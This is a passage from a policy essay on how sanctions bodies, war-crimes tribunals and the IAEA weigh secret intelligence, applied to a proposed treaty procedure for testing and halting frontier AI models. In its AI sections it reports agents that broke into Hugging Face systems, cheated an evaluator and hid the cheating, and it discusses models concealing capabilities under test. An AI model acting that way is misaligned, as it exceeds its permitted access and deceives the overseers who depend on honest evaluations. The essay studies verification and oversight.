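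The success rate of petitions has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019) recorded 57 granted and 17 refused by February 2019, or 77% granted. Subtracting those figures from the 2025 totals leaves 15 granted and 16 refused, or 48%. This does not show that the office has become stricter, because the people with the weakest cases against them, many dating from the rush of listings in 2001, may well have applied first, and some later petitions came from people whom the committee had already refused once.

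Few people now apply. The office accepted only one new petition in the year to March 2025, and Malanjum thought many people on the list did not know the office existed. He had proposed referring every new listing to the Ombudsperson automatically, but the resolution the Council adopted in June 2024 still requires the listed person to apply.

Outsiders cannot assess how well the office handles classified evidence, because its comprehensive reports are confidential and it never names people whose petitions fail. In September 2024 a UN member state suggested publishing the reports in successful cases. Malanjum supported publishing redacted versions but warned that governments might share less if they expected publication.

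### Independence, vacancies and scope

The Ombudsperson has no separate institution. The same UN Secretariat department administers both the office and the committee that receives its recommendations, which could make the committee appear able to influence the Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson is legally a consultant, so does not qualify for a UN travel document. Malanjum carried a certificate that border authorities often did not recognise, and the Secretariat also gave him a letter confirming his employment.

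The Secretariat replied in November 2023, telling the committee that it had introduced several informal protections since 2016 and that the office's staff worked only on the office's business. Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage the staff independently. He objected that these arrangements depended on the goodwill of current officials, and asked for a status that would give the Ombudsperson formal authority over the office. The committee had failed to agree on the same idea in 2016. In 2024 the Council asked the Secretariat to strengthen the office further but did not change the Ombudsperson's status.

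Funding affects the evidence the Ombudsperson can gather as well as the office's independence. In one recent case the Ombudsperson had to cancel an interview with a petitioner and meetings with officials because the UN had no funds for the trip. The trip went ahead after the committee allowed two extra months and the petitioner agreed. But some governments will discuss sensitive security information only in person, so without a travel budget the Ombudsperson may never hear it.

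Gaps between Ombudspersons are harder to repair because there is no deputy. The post was empty from 8 August 2017 to 18 July 2018 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018). The next Ombudsperson resigned with effect from 17 December 2021 and submitted two reports early so that petitioners would not have to wait for a successor (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was appointed in January 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022). In March 2025 he gave almost seven months' notice of his own resignation, to avoid another gap after 1 October.

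The office's biggest limitation is that it covers only one list (United Nations, 2023). People under UN sanctions over North Korea, Sudan or Congo still have to use the focal point. So do those on the Taliban list, which the Council separated from the Al-Qaida list in June 2011, on the same day it strengthened the Ombudsperson's office. In July 2024 the Council allowed the focal point to do more than pass petitions on, but did not let it make recommendations that take effect unless every member objects.

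The Council has a political reason to treat the lists differently. In some conflicts it uses sanctions as leverage in peace talks, and it may want to decide for itself when to lift them. That could justify keeping sanctions on a militia leader who is still negotiating, but not denying an independent review to a trader who says the committee has confused him with someone else.

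## When undisclosed information may start an inquiry, support a finding or decide it

The UN sanctions Ombudsperson can recommend keeping someone on the list partly because of a transcript that the person has never seen. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal could not have convicted anyone on such a transcript while it stayed secret, but the prosecutor could have used it to decide what to investigate. The table compares what different bodies may do with information they cannot disclose to the accused, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

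| Body | May it open an inquiry? | May it support a finding? | May it be the sole basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICTY, ICC and Lebanon tribunal | Yes | No, the accused must see it first | No |
| International Court of Justice | Does not arise, since states bring the cases | No, though a refusal to produce it might | No |
| UN panels of experts | Yes | Yes, after checks against independent sources | Not under the 2006 standards, which are non-binding |
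| Team monitoring Islamic State and Al-Qaida | Yes | Yes, attributed to unnamed states | Only as a claim by one state |
| IAEA | Yes | Yes, after corroboration | Not under its stated practice |
| UN sanctions committee, adding a name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ombudsperson, reviewing a name | Does not arise, since the listed person applies | Yes, but the petitioner should be able to answer the core of it | Not ruled out |
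| EU courts, reviewing a listing | Does not arise, since the listed person sues | Yes, with less weight if the person could not answer it | Not ruled out |

### Why the rules tighten

Every investigating body in the table may start an inquiry from a secret tip, but only the sanctions committee may freely base a decision on one. The main reason is the harm a mistake would do. If letting a real arms shipment through does ten times as much harm as stopping an innocent ship, inspectors should search any ship with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of carrying arms. Of eleven ships at exactly that chance, on average one carries arms and ten do not, so letting all eleven through would do as much harm as stopping them all.

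In a criminal trial the weights are usually the other way round. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, judges should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. A secret report can easily raise a suspicion above 9%, but rarely above 91%, because the other side has had no chance to find its mistakes.

A search also tends to expose a wrong tip, because inspectors open the containers and find harmless goods such as cosmetics. A conviction or an asset freeze does not test the information behind it, so that information has to be checked beforehand.

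The sanctions committee does not fit this pattern, since it can freeze someone's money on the word of one government. This is probably because the committee's decisions are made by governments, which also supply the secrets. The stricter rules came later, from EU judges and from an Ombudsperson who does not represent any state.

### The arithmetic of a second source

Suppose a panel of experts suspects that a freighter is carrying rifles to a militia under embargo. Based on earlier ships on the same route, the experts put the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A government then tells them in confidence that the rifles are on board. The experts judge that they would be four times as likely to receive such a report if it were true as if it were false, so they multiply the odds by four, following Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability.

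- **One report:** the odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, or 50%.
- **Two independent reports:** the odds are 16 to 4, or 80%.
- **Two reports, the second copied from the first:** the odds stay at 4 to 4, or 50%.
- **A copied pair and a direct inspection:** if what the inspectors see is nine times likelier when the claim is true, the odds are 36 to 4, or 90%.

Here, one report and an inspection are worth more than two independent reports. With all three, the probability would be about 97%.

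These figures assume that the starting odds are about right and that the factor of four allows for every way a report can be wrong, including lies. They also assume that the reports are independent, meaning that, whether or not the rifles exist, an error in one report does not make an error in the other more likely. Reports from two governments with separate agents in the same port are not independent if both agents heard the same rumour. The inspection must also be independent of the tip, which it is not if the informer planted the rifles.

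The experts usually will not know whether the second report is a copy. Suppose they think there is an even chance that it is. Suppose also that an independent government would report rifles 80% of the time if they were there and 20% of the time if they were not, while a copy would arrive whether or not they were there. The second report is then 90% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The probability rises from 50% to 60%, well short of the 80% that a report known to be independent would give.

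Forgery and selective supply reduce the factor of four. If a forger would have produced the same cargo list whether or not rifles were on board, the list leaves the probability at 20%.

Selective supply is harder to detect because every document may be genuine. Suppose a government dislikes the ship's owner, so it passes on anything suspicious and withholds anything innocent. It would find something incriminating to share 80% of the time if the ship carried arms, and 60% of the time if it did not. Its report multiplies the odds that the ship carried arms by four-thirds, which raises the probability from 20% to 25%. Experts who do not know about the withheld documents may still multiply the odds by the full factor of four.

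### The Niger documents

The IAEA faces all three problems because it accepts intelligence from states about other states. Such intelligence is a small share of the information it receives. States send it around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports each year, and its inspectors gather much of the rest. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes information from third parties as potentially important, but says that some of it was found, when checked, to be "lacking in credibility".

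The best-known example came just before the Iraq war. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, his statement to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that several states had provided documents pointing to an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. He told the Council that the documents were "not authentic".

The inspectors first asked the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied any sale. Iraq gave a full account of its relations with Niger and suggested that an official's visit in February 1999 might have started the story. A denial from an accused state proves little, so the inspectors also obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government. They compared the letters' layout, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers, and outside experts agreed with their conclusion.

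Some of the mistakes were crude. CNN (2003), citing unnamed sources, reported that one letter had a "childlike" version of the president's signature. Another was dated October 2000 but was on the paper of a 1980s military government, and its supposed signer had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

The number of states involved had added little evidence. ElBaradei said the reports of recent uranium deals were based on these documents, so governments that repeated the story were repeating one forgery. A CIA memorandum dated 11 March 2003, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, records that the United States had received the documents from another government. The United States passed them to the IAEA in February, at the IAEA's request, and expressed concern about their veracity.

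The inspectors could expose the forgery because they had the papers and real letters to compare them with. If Washington had offered only a summary of Niger's alleged agreement to sell uranium, they would have had no signature to check. ElBaradei limited his conclusion to these specific allegations, which he called unfounded, and said the agency would follow up any other evidence of attempts to import nuclear material.

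### The file on Iran

Eight years later the IAEA had to judge a much larger collection. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (8 November 2011) examined whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Much of the detail came from the "alleged studies documentation", the agency's name for over a thousand pages that one state had supplied. The documentation included letters, videos and engineering drawings, and covered high explosives, uranium processing and a missile warhead redesigned for a new payload.

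Sanger and Broad (2011) reported in the New York Times that the inspectors knew people would compare their findings with the flawed intelligence on Iraq. They therefore devoted a section to credibility, which describes these checks:

- They met the state that supplied the documents several times, and questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources.
- They compared the documents with material from more than ten states, including financial records and the travel of people said to be involved.
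- They used satellite images, published research and the results of their own inspections.
- They interviewed people who had taken part in relevant activities, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran.
- They put some of the material to Iran, which confirmed certain names, places and organisations.

The agency concluded that the information was "overall, credible". It found that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some activities might still be going on. It admitted that it understood the later period less well because it had less information.

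Iran had replied to the alleged studies documentation in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment that called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", mainly citing faults in form and format. The agency seemed unimpressed, but the same kind of faults had exposed the Niger papers as forgeries. Iran also complained that it had not seen the originals. The complaint was reasonable because nobody can properly examine a signature or a file's history from a partial copy.

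The agency was not free to give Iran everything. The IAEA (2009) said that it described third-party information to its board once it had corroborated the material and the provider had authorised it to share the material with Iran. It also acknowledged having "limited means" to establish independently whether such information was true. An original document might also have shown Iran who had copied it. But Iran could have answered a good deal without the originals, for example by producing the people named in the documents. According to the agency, Iran had not engaged substantively on the subject since August 2008.

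Critics also disputed the claim that the evidence came from many sources. Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an Iranian commentary whose title refers to the IAEA's new director general, Yukiya Amano, argued that all of it came from one laptop, allegedly stolen from an Iranian official in 2004. If so, the material from ten other states would be worth no more as evidence than the copied report about the freighter.

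Parts of the IAEA's 2011 report are hard to reconcile with the laptop theory. Iran told the agency that it had developed fast-acting detonators of the type described in the documents, though it said they were for civil and conventional military use. The agency also confirmed that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, through three separate routes that included an interview with him. His stated job was to help make tiny industrial diamonds. These facts do not depend on the laptop, but they do not establish the purpose of the work.

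Other parts look vulnerable. One state told the agency about a large explosives test in 2003, and the agency noted that the size of the device matched the warhead payload in the alleged studies documentation. The match is good corroboration if different states supplied the test information and the documentation from separate sources, but if one state supplied both, it might only mean that the state's files are consistent with each other. The agency's report does not identify who supplied either, so readers cannot tell which is the case.

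"Overall, credible" was therefore a fair description of the collection, particularly for the years before 2004, but it didn't mean that every page was credible. A reader who wanted to rely on the 2003 test alone would have needed to know more about the source of the report describing it.

### The IAEA in 2025 and 2026

The dispute became part of a wider argument about how inspectors should use intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reported that Russian diplomats had begun to complain of "intelligence-driven" inspections. Crisis Group quoted Amano's reply that the agency did not take any information "at face value".

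By 2014 the IAEA had described its procedure in more detail. A group of specialists for each country assesses everything the agency holds on that country, and other officials then review the group's report. If outside information raises a concern, the agency always approaches the state first and may then ask for an inspection. The agency's current public account, *Information collection and evaluation*, describes essentially the same approach, in which staff validate third-party information and then look for corroboration.

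Iran disputes that such information can create any duty to answer. In its Permanent Mission's *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014), Iran argued that open-source information does not entitle the agency to demand anything beyond the safeguards agreement. After Israel announced in 2018 that it had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, Iran said the same about intelligence. Russia in Global Affairs quotes Iran's position that forwarding papers based on "fabricated information" creates no obligation to consider the agency's requests. Accepting that argument would make secret sites very hard to find, because states do not declare them.

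The same article claims that third-party information lay behind almost all of the IAEA board's findings that states had broken their obligations. That can be true even though such information is a tiny part of what the agency receives, because accounting reports mostly confirm what a state has declared, and the serious disputes are about what it has left out.

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of Iran "based on all information available". The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is dated 31 May. It found that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that all three places had been part of an undeclared structured programme until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's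 Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) counts four sites under investigation since 2019. The fourth is Marivan, the area where the 2011 report had placed the explosives tests.

Iran accused Israel of supplying false information for the IAEA report, according to VOV World's *Iran rejects IAEA report on nuclear activities*. Iran's formal reply, the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, said there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes. The accusation matters less where the IAEA has its own results. Israel publicly named Turquzabad in 2018, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples they took there the following year. Unless someone planted those particles, Israel's motives cannot explain them.

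Inspectors can no longer do that kind of work at the sites that matter most. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has not let the agency back into the damaged ones. By November 2026 the agency had inspected only one facility in Iran since the strikes, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The agency could not verify what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it should check every month under its guidelines. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

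*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. It also fears leaks. Washington has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the IAEA about keeping inspection findings confidential. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports that the country's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies.

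These fears make intelligence harder to check just as the IAEA needs it more. Suppose two governments now tell the agency that Iran has moved its uranium to a particular tunnel. The agency can buy satellite images and ask both governments how they know, but it cannot take samples inside the tunnel. If the two reports share a source, its confidence may stay near 50%, as in the freighter example.

### When the accused cannot learn how a case began

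Rules that allow a secret report to be used only as a lead are supposed to avoid most of these problems, because the report never counts as evidence. Defence lawyers can object that it still shapes the case. The accused may never learn that a rival government chose the target, that an informer was paid, or that the tip was obtained under torture. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a demand that the agency disclose the origin of any information it did not gather through inspections, and defend its credibility openly before the board.

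The usual reply is that the accused can see and challenge all the evidence that counts against them. Inspectors who find rifles on a freighter do not need to prove how they knew which ship to stop, and the rifles are just as real if the tip came from an enemy of the owner. If the tip was false, the search should find nothing. If inspectors had to disclose the source of every tip, they would also stop receiving them, and some shipments would get through.

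This reply is convincing when the new evidence is a rifle or a mass grave, but weaker when the evidence is ambiguous, such as a detonator that also has civilian uses. An investigator who has read a secret report about a weapons programme may assume the detonator is part of it, and the accused cannot challenge that assumption without knowing its source. The reply also fails if the tip's provider arranged the discovery, for instance by directing investigators to a witness it had coached.

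When a state chooses which leads to supply, it causes a different kind of unfairness, because every case may be sound while the crimes of the state's allies go uninvestigated. Telling an accused person where the tip came from would not fix this, since it would not change whether he is guilty. Investigators would have to look for leads about the state's allies as well.

An independent reviewer could reduce the more serious risks here too, by checking whether the provider of a tip also supplied the supposedly new evidence. In 2014, the IAEA described the review stages for its country assessments, all of which were internal to its safeguards department. A state that suspects a tip was forged or copied therefore has to trust the department that acted on it.

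## Applying these rules to an international finding about AI capability

No international body can yet order a state or company to stop training an AI model that has become too capable. As of late 2026, existing international bodies study AI, test it or advise on it, and stronger powers have only been proposed. A body that had to make a finding about AI capability would therefore have to write its own rules on secret evidence.

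### What exists and what people have proposed

The UN has a fact-finding body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a document. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the panel's 40 members to assess existing research, excludes military matters from their work and requires their reports to be "non-prescriptive". Governments approved the members by 117 votes to two, according to dig.watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel is independent at least on paper, since its own *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

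That September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single incident. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the panel's choice of case and its opacity, and think it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem. For capability findings, the bigger limitation is that the panel would have very little to assess if a company disclosed nothing.

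Britain, the United States and several other governments run institutes that test AI models. The institutes have cooperated through an international network since 2024, but the network cannot make anyone submit a model for testing. Outside evaluators also depend heavily on companies' goodwill. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, but the companies can withdraw that promise.

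Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. None of them mentions intelligence supplied by states or a power to halt training. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

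*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further. It would ban training runs that use more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

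This trigger depends on computing power, so inspectors could apply it by tracking chips, without a capability finding. But better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can get from the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts some research. A capability trigger would catch a dangerous model however little computing it needed, but somebody would have to decide what the model could do.

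The draft relies heavily on intelligence from states, whose agencies would help find undeclared chips. One article covers intelligence gathering and inspections of suspicious sites. Reports on banned research would go to an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's staff might borrow practices such as originator control, which they note can shut out even oversight bodies. Borrowing that practice would be a mistake where someone has to check a finding. The ICC's judges stopped the Lubanga case because they could not read documents the prosecutor had promised to keep secret.

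### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The United States already holds secret evidence of this kind. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

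VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the findings differently. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime.

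Both accounts may be true, but finding a weakness is not the same as being able to break encryption, and a foreign government cannot find out how close the models are to doing so. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods could help attackers before banks and governments had replaced their encryption. American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work. But if a treaty had required training to halt once a model reached a set level of code-breaking ability, no other party could have checked whether an American model had reached it.

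Outsiders could check much more of what the same company published in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

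### How capability evidence differs

Courts and sanctions panels mostly investigate things that have already happened, such as a massacre or an arms shipment. A capability finding concerns what a model can do, even if it has never done it. A successful demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence of an ability than a failed one is of its absence. Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 70% of the time when the model has it, and wrongly reports it 2% of the time when the model does not. A positive result raises the probability to 97%, but a negative result lowers it only to 23%.

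The model may have failed because the inspectors gave it poor instructions or too few tools. It may also have hidden what it could do. In the OpenAI incident, the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal the cheating, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The great advantage of this kind of evidence is that inspectors can produce it again. If they have access to a model, they can give it new problems later, and the result does not depend on how anyone first learned about the model. A judge could not rerun the Belgrade meeting at which, by Wesley Clark's account, Milošević admitted warning Mladić.

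The evidence may also be dangerous in itself. Publishing the serial number of a mortar round does little harm, but readers could learn how to break a cipher from a record of a model doing so. Under Rule 70, the main difficulty was hiding a source from the accused. In an AI case, a state whose own developer built the model can usually see the test record safely, but the public and other states should not see it. A hearing in camera would therefore often be enough, with no need for an ex parte one.

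Delay in reaching a finding about AI capability does more harm than delay in most trials. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Yassine Chekkouri's petition to the UN sanctions Ombudsperson took 14 months. At the rates the panel found, the tasks AI can do would become between four and 11 times as complex in that time.

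Finally, the state that supplies the information may be competing with the state it accuses. If its report halts the other state's training, the accuser gains time to catch up or pull ahead.

### An invented case: taking in the report

Suppose a group of states has signed a treaty that calls for a halt to training when a model can match a team of expert AI researchers on at least eight of ten research projects without human help. An inspection agency investigates, and a council of member states orders any halt. In March, state A tells the agency in confidence that a developer in state B ran ten such projects in February and that its new model succeeded in nine. State A knows this because it has been reading the developer's internal messages. No such treaty exists, and the procedure below is a suggestion based on the precedents.

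State A will probably want the agency to use its report only as a lead to other evidence, as under the ICTY's Rule 70(B). Those terms suit the agency, which mainly needs the report to decide which model to test. But the agency should insist that state A show the original messages to a few named reviewers and explain how it got them. State A should also say at the start which facts the agency may put to state B. The Ombudsperson negotiates standing terms with governments before cases begin, and the agency would save weeks by doing the same.

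State A may decide that these terms are too risky and say nothing. Its access to a rival developer's messages could be worth more to it than one halt, and every additional reader is someone state B could hack or bribe. Many governments, including Russia's and China's, have no standing terms with the Ombudsperson. The agency would certainly lose some tips this way, but it could cope with that better than a prosecutor could, because it can test models without a tip.

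### Screening it and looking for contrary evidence

Three reviewers, none of them from state A or state B, then read the file in camera and ex parte. In the Blaškić case, the ICTY's appeals judges similarly suggested that one judge read a state's documents alone. That precedent fits only in part, because a judge can recognise an order to move troops, but it takes an AI researcher to ask whether the ten projects were hard or whether the model had seen the answers during training. The reviewers should not vote on the final finding, because state B cannot answer what they have read. State B should also have a special counsel, like the one the Lebanon tribunal's rules allowed for the accused, to read the file and argue against it.

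Finding reviewers whom both states trust would be difficult. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and state A could use its security clearances to choose who checks its claims. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a pool of reviewers before any dispute arises. The UN General Assembly requires candidates for its scientific panel to disclose financial and personal interests, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. Those rules are a reasonable start, but they do not address a state's control over security clearances.

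The reviewers would next look for reasons the report might be wrong. A criminal prosecutor must disclose exculpatory material, and the equivalent here would include messages showing that engineers had helped the model or that it had failed an earlier attempt. State A would search its files for such messages and have a senior official sign a statement that it had handed over everything it found. The Blaškić judges wanted a similar signature from a minister who withheld a document. The reviewers could also ask other states what they know, making sure that an ally's report was not copied from state A's, and check whether the developer had enough chips to train such a model.

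But nobody can verify the official's statement. State A might pass on the message announcing nine successes and withhold the one that corrected the figure to six. The reviewers should therefore decide only whether the report justifies a test. A fairly low probability that the report is correct is enough to justify one, since an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary halt.

### Testing the model

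The agency should then ask state B to let it test the model, much as the IAEA asks for an inspection. This suits a capability finding better than any method the courts use, because the inspectors can replace a secret report with their own results.

If the request arrived just after the developer's private test, state B might guess that someone was reading its messages. The agency could make this less obvious by regularly testing the leading developers in every member state and moving state B's turn forward. State B would also find it harder to complain that the agency had singled it out, because developers in state A would face the same tests.

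The inspectors bring ten unpublished projects and run the model on the developer's own computers, so the model never leaves state B. They record a digital fingerprint of the model so they can recognise it later. They have not seen state A's file, so it cannot influence their scoring. The council receives the score but not the model's solutions, because those could show other developers how to build something stronger. State B keeps the full record.

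State B could cheat by presenting a weaker model or training the real one to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. A fingerprint does not help if the inspectors have the wrong model from the start, so they would need to compare the model with the developer's training records and chip use. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun some of the work a developer has declared, to check the declaration. Even with these checks, a negative result would be inconclusive. A positive result is much harder to dispute, and it would make state A's file unnecessary, just as the search of the Aya 1 made the American tip unnecessary to the Libya panel.

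### State B's reply

State B should get longer to reply than Rwanda did over M23, because it and its developer have most of the evidence. The Ombudsperson's principle also requires that state B know the core of the allegation, which here is that a particular model can complete enough research projects to reach the trigger. The agency can tell state B this without mentioning the intercepted messages.

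State B might answer that engineers corrected the model's mistakes in February, or that the developer's projects were easier than the treaty's. The right of reply works better here than it did for Rwanda because a new test can settle both points, whereas nobody could restage a Rwandan general's movements in May 2012.

State B might use the time to delete records or move the model to a military site. The agency should therefore use the letter that sets out the allegation to tell state B to preserve the model and its training records, and should set a short deadline, perhaps ten days. State B may disobey, but if the treaty requires developers to keep training records, missing records would be stronger evidence against state B than the blacked-out minutes were against Serbia.

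### If state B refuses access

Suppose state B refuses the test on national security grounds. The council could draw an inference from the refusal, as ICC judges can. The ICJ's reasoning in the Corfu Channel case supports giving the council fairly wide latitude to do so, because state B has exclusive control of the model.

The refusal would still be weak evidence, because state B could have reasons to refuse even if it has no dangerous model. Its army may use the model, or it may suspect that some inspectors work for state A. If a state with a dangerous model would refuse 80% of the time, and a state without one would refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that state B has one from 50% to only about 62%.

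A treaty could avoid this guesswork by attaching a consequence to the refusal itself. Scher and colleagues propose such a rule for chips. If inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure that the chips are not doing banned work, the operator has to switch them off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Under a similar rule, state B would have to pause its developer's training because it had refused the test, and nobody would have to claim to know what the model could do.

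State A could abuse such a rule by sending in tips about projects that state B could never show to foreigners. The reviewers would stop some of these, and the agency could offer alternatives, such as inspectors from countries that state B accepts. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites. A powerful state might still refuse everything. The United States would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors test the models behind the December findings while its intelligence officials worry about China stealing the work. The council would probably have little more power over its strongest members than the ICTY had over a disobedient state.

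### The finding

The Sudan panel left readers to work out from its verbs how sure it was. The agency should instead choose between results that the treaty defines:

- **Reached:** inspectors saw the model pass the test, or other evidence that state B has been able to examine proves that it can.
- **Suspected:** there is a reasonable and credible basis for thinking the model can pass, and state B has not shown otherwise.
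- **Not shown:** the evidence does not support either of the other results. This does not mean that the model is safe.

The second of these uses the Ombudsperson's test, which suits a short precaution but is too weak for a long halt. State A's report could contribute to a result of "suspected" only if a source independent of the report supported it. The 2006 standards for UN panels include much the same condition.

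Publishing the result could do harm, because it would tell other developers that the capability is within reach. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by announcing that the weaknesses existed but keeping the methods secret. The agency could publish the result, the number of tests and any dissent among its inspectors. Outsiders would still have to take the scores on trust, which is a drawback, though a smaller one than having no independent test at all.

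If state B or a close ally could block the council's decision, the procedure would work only against weaker states. Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel with a single vote. A rule that let a finding stand unless every council member objected would help, much like the rule that protects the Ombudsperson's recommendations. But the states with the most advanced AI are the least likely to accept it.

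### A temporary halt or a lasting one

A result of "suspected" should lead to a temporary halt at most. Suppose halting a harmless project for 30 days does one unit of harm, and letting a dangerous one continue for 30 days does 20. The council should then order a halt whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Once the reviewers had checked State A's report, it could easily justify a 30-day halt. It would not justify a lasting one, because the council would learn much more from a test within those 30 days.

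State B could reasonably object that its developer may lose its lead during a 30-day pause, which might be what state A wanted. Making comparable developers in state A pause for the same period could address this, because a false report would then set back state A too. But it would also discourage honest reports.

A temporary halt can also become a lasting one without any better evidence, as a preventive asset freeze under UN sanctions can. The halt should therefore end automatically after 30 days unless the test is positive or state B refuses to allow it. If state B refuses, the halt could continue until that state allows a test, with regular reviews like those the ICC's appeals judges required for a conditional stay.

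A lasting halt should require a result of "reached", and the treaty would have to define what must stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce a research ban but leaves open which research to ban. The definition matters a great deal in this example because the model already exists and can do AI research. If the developer stopped training but kept using the model, it could spend the halt designing a successor. A ban on such use therefore matters more here than a ban on training, but Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that an existing AI is not doing dangerous work than that nobody is training a new one.

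States would also want to know how a lasting halt could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares such agreements with START, the 1991 nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. START ran for 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months gives other states a long time to respond when the withdrawing country has to build missiles. It would give them little time with AI, which doubles the complexity of the tasks it can do about every six months at the rates the UN panel reported.

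To lift the halt, the parties would need evidence that the developer could now control the model, or that the trigger had been set too low. Retesting the model would not provide this evidence, because a model that passed in March will normally still pass in September. The developer would have to prove that it could control the model with its own safety research, which it might also want to keep secret.
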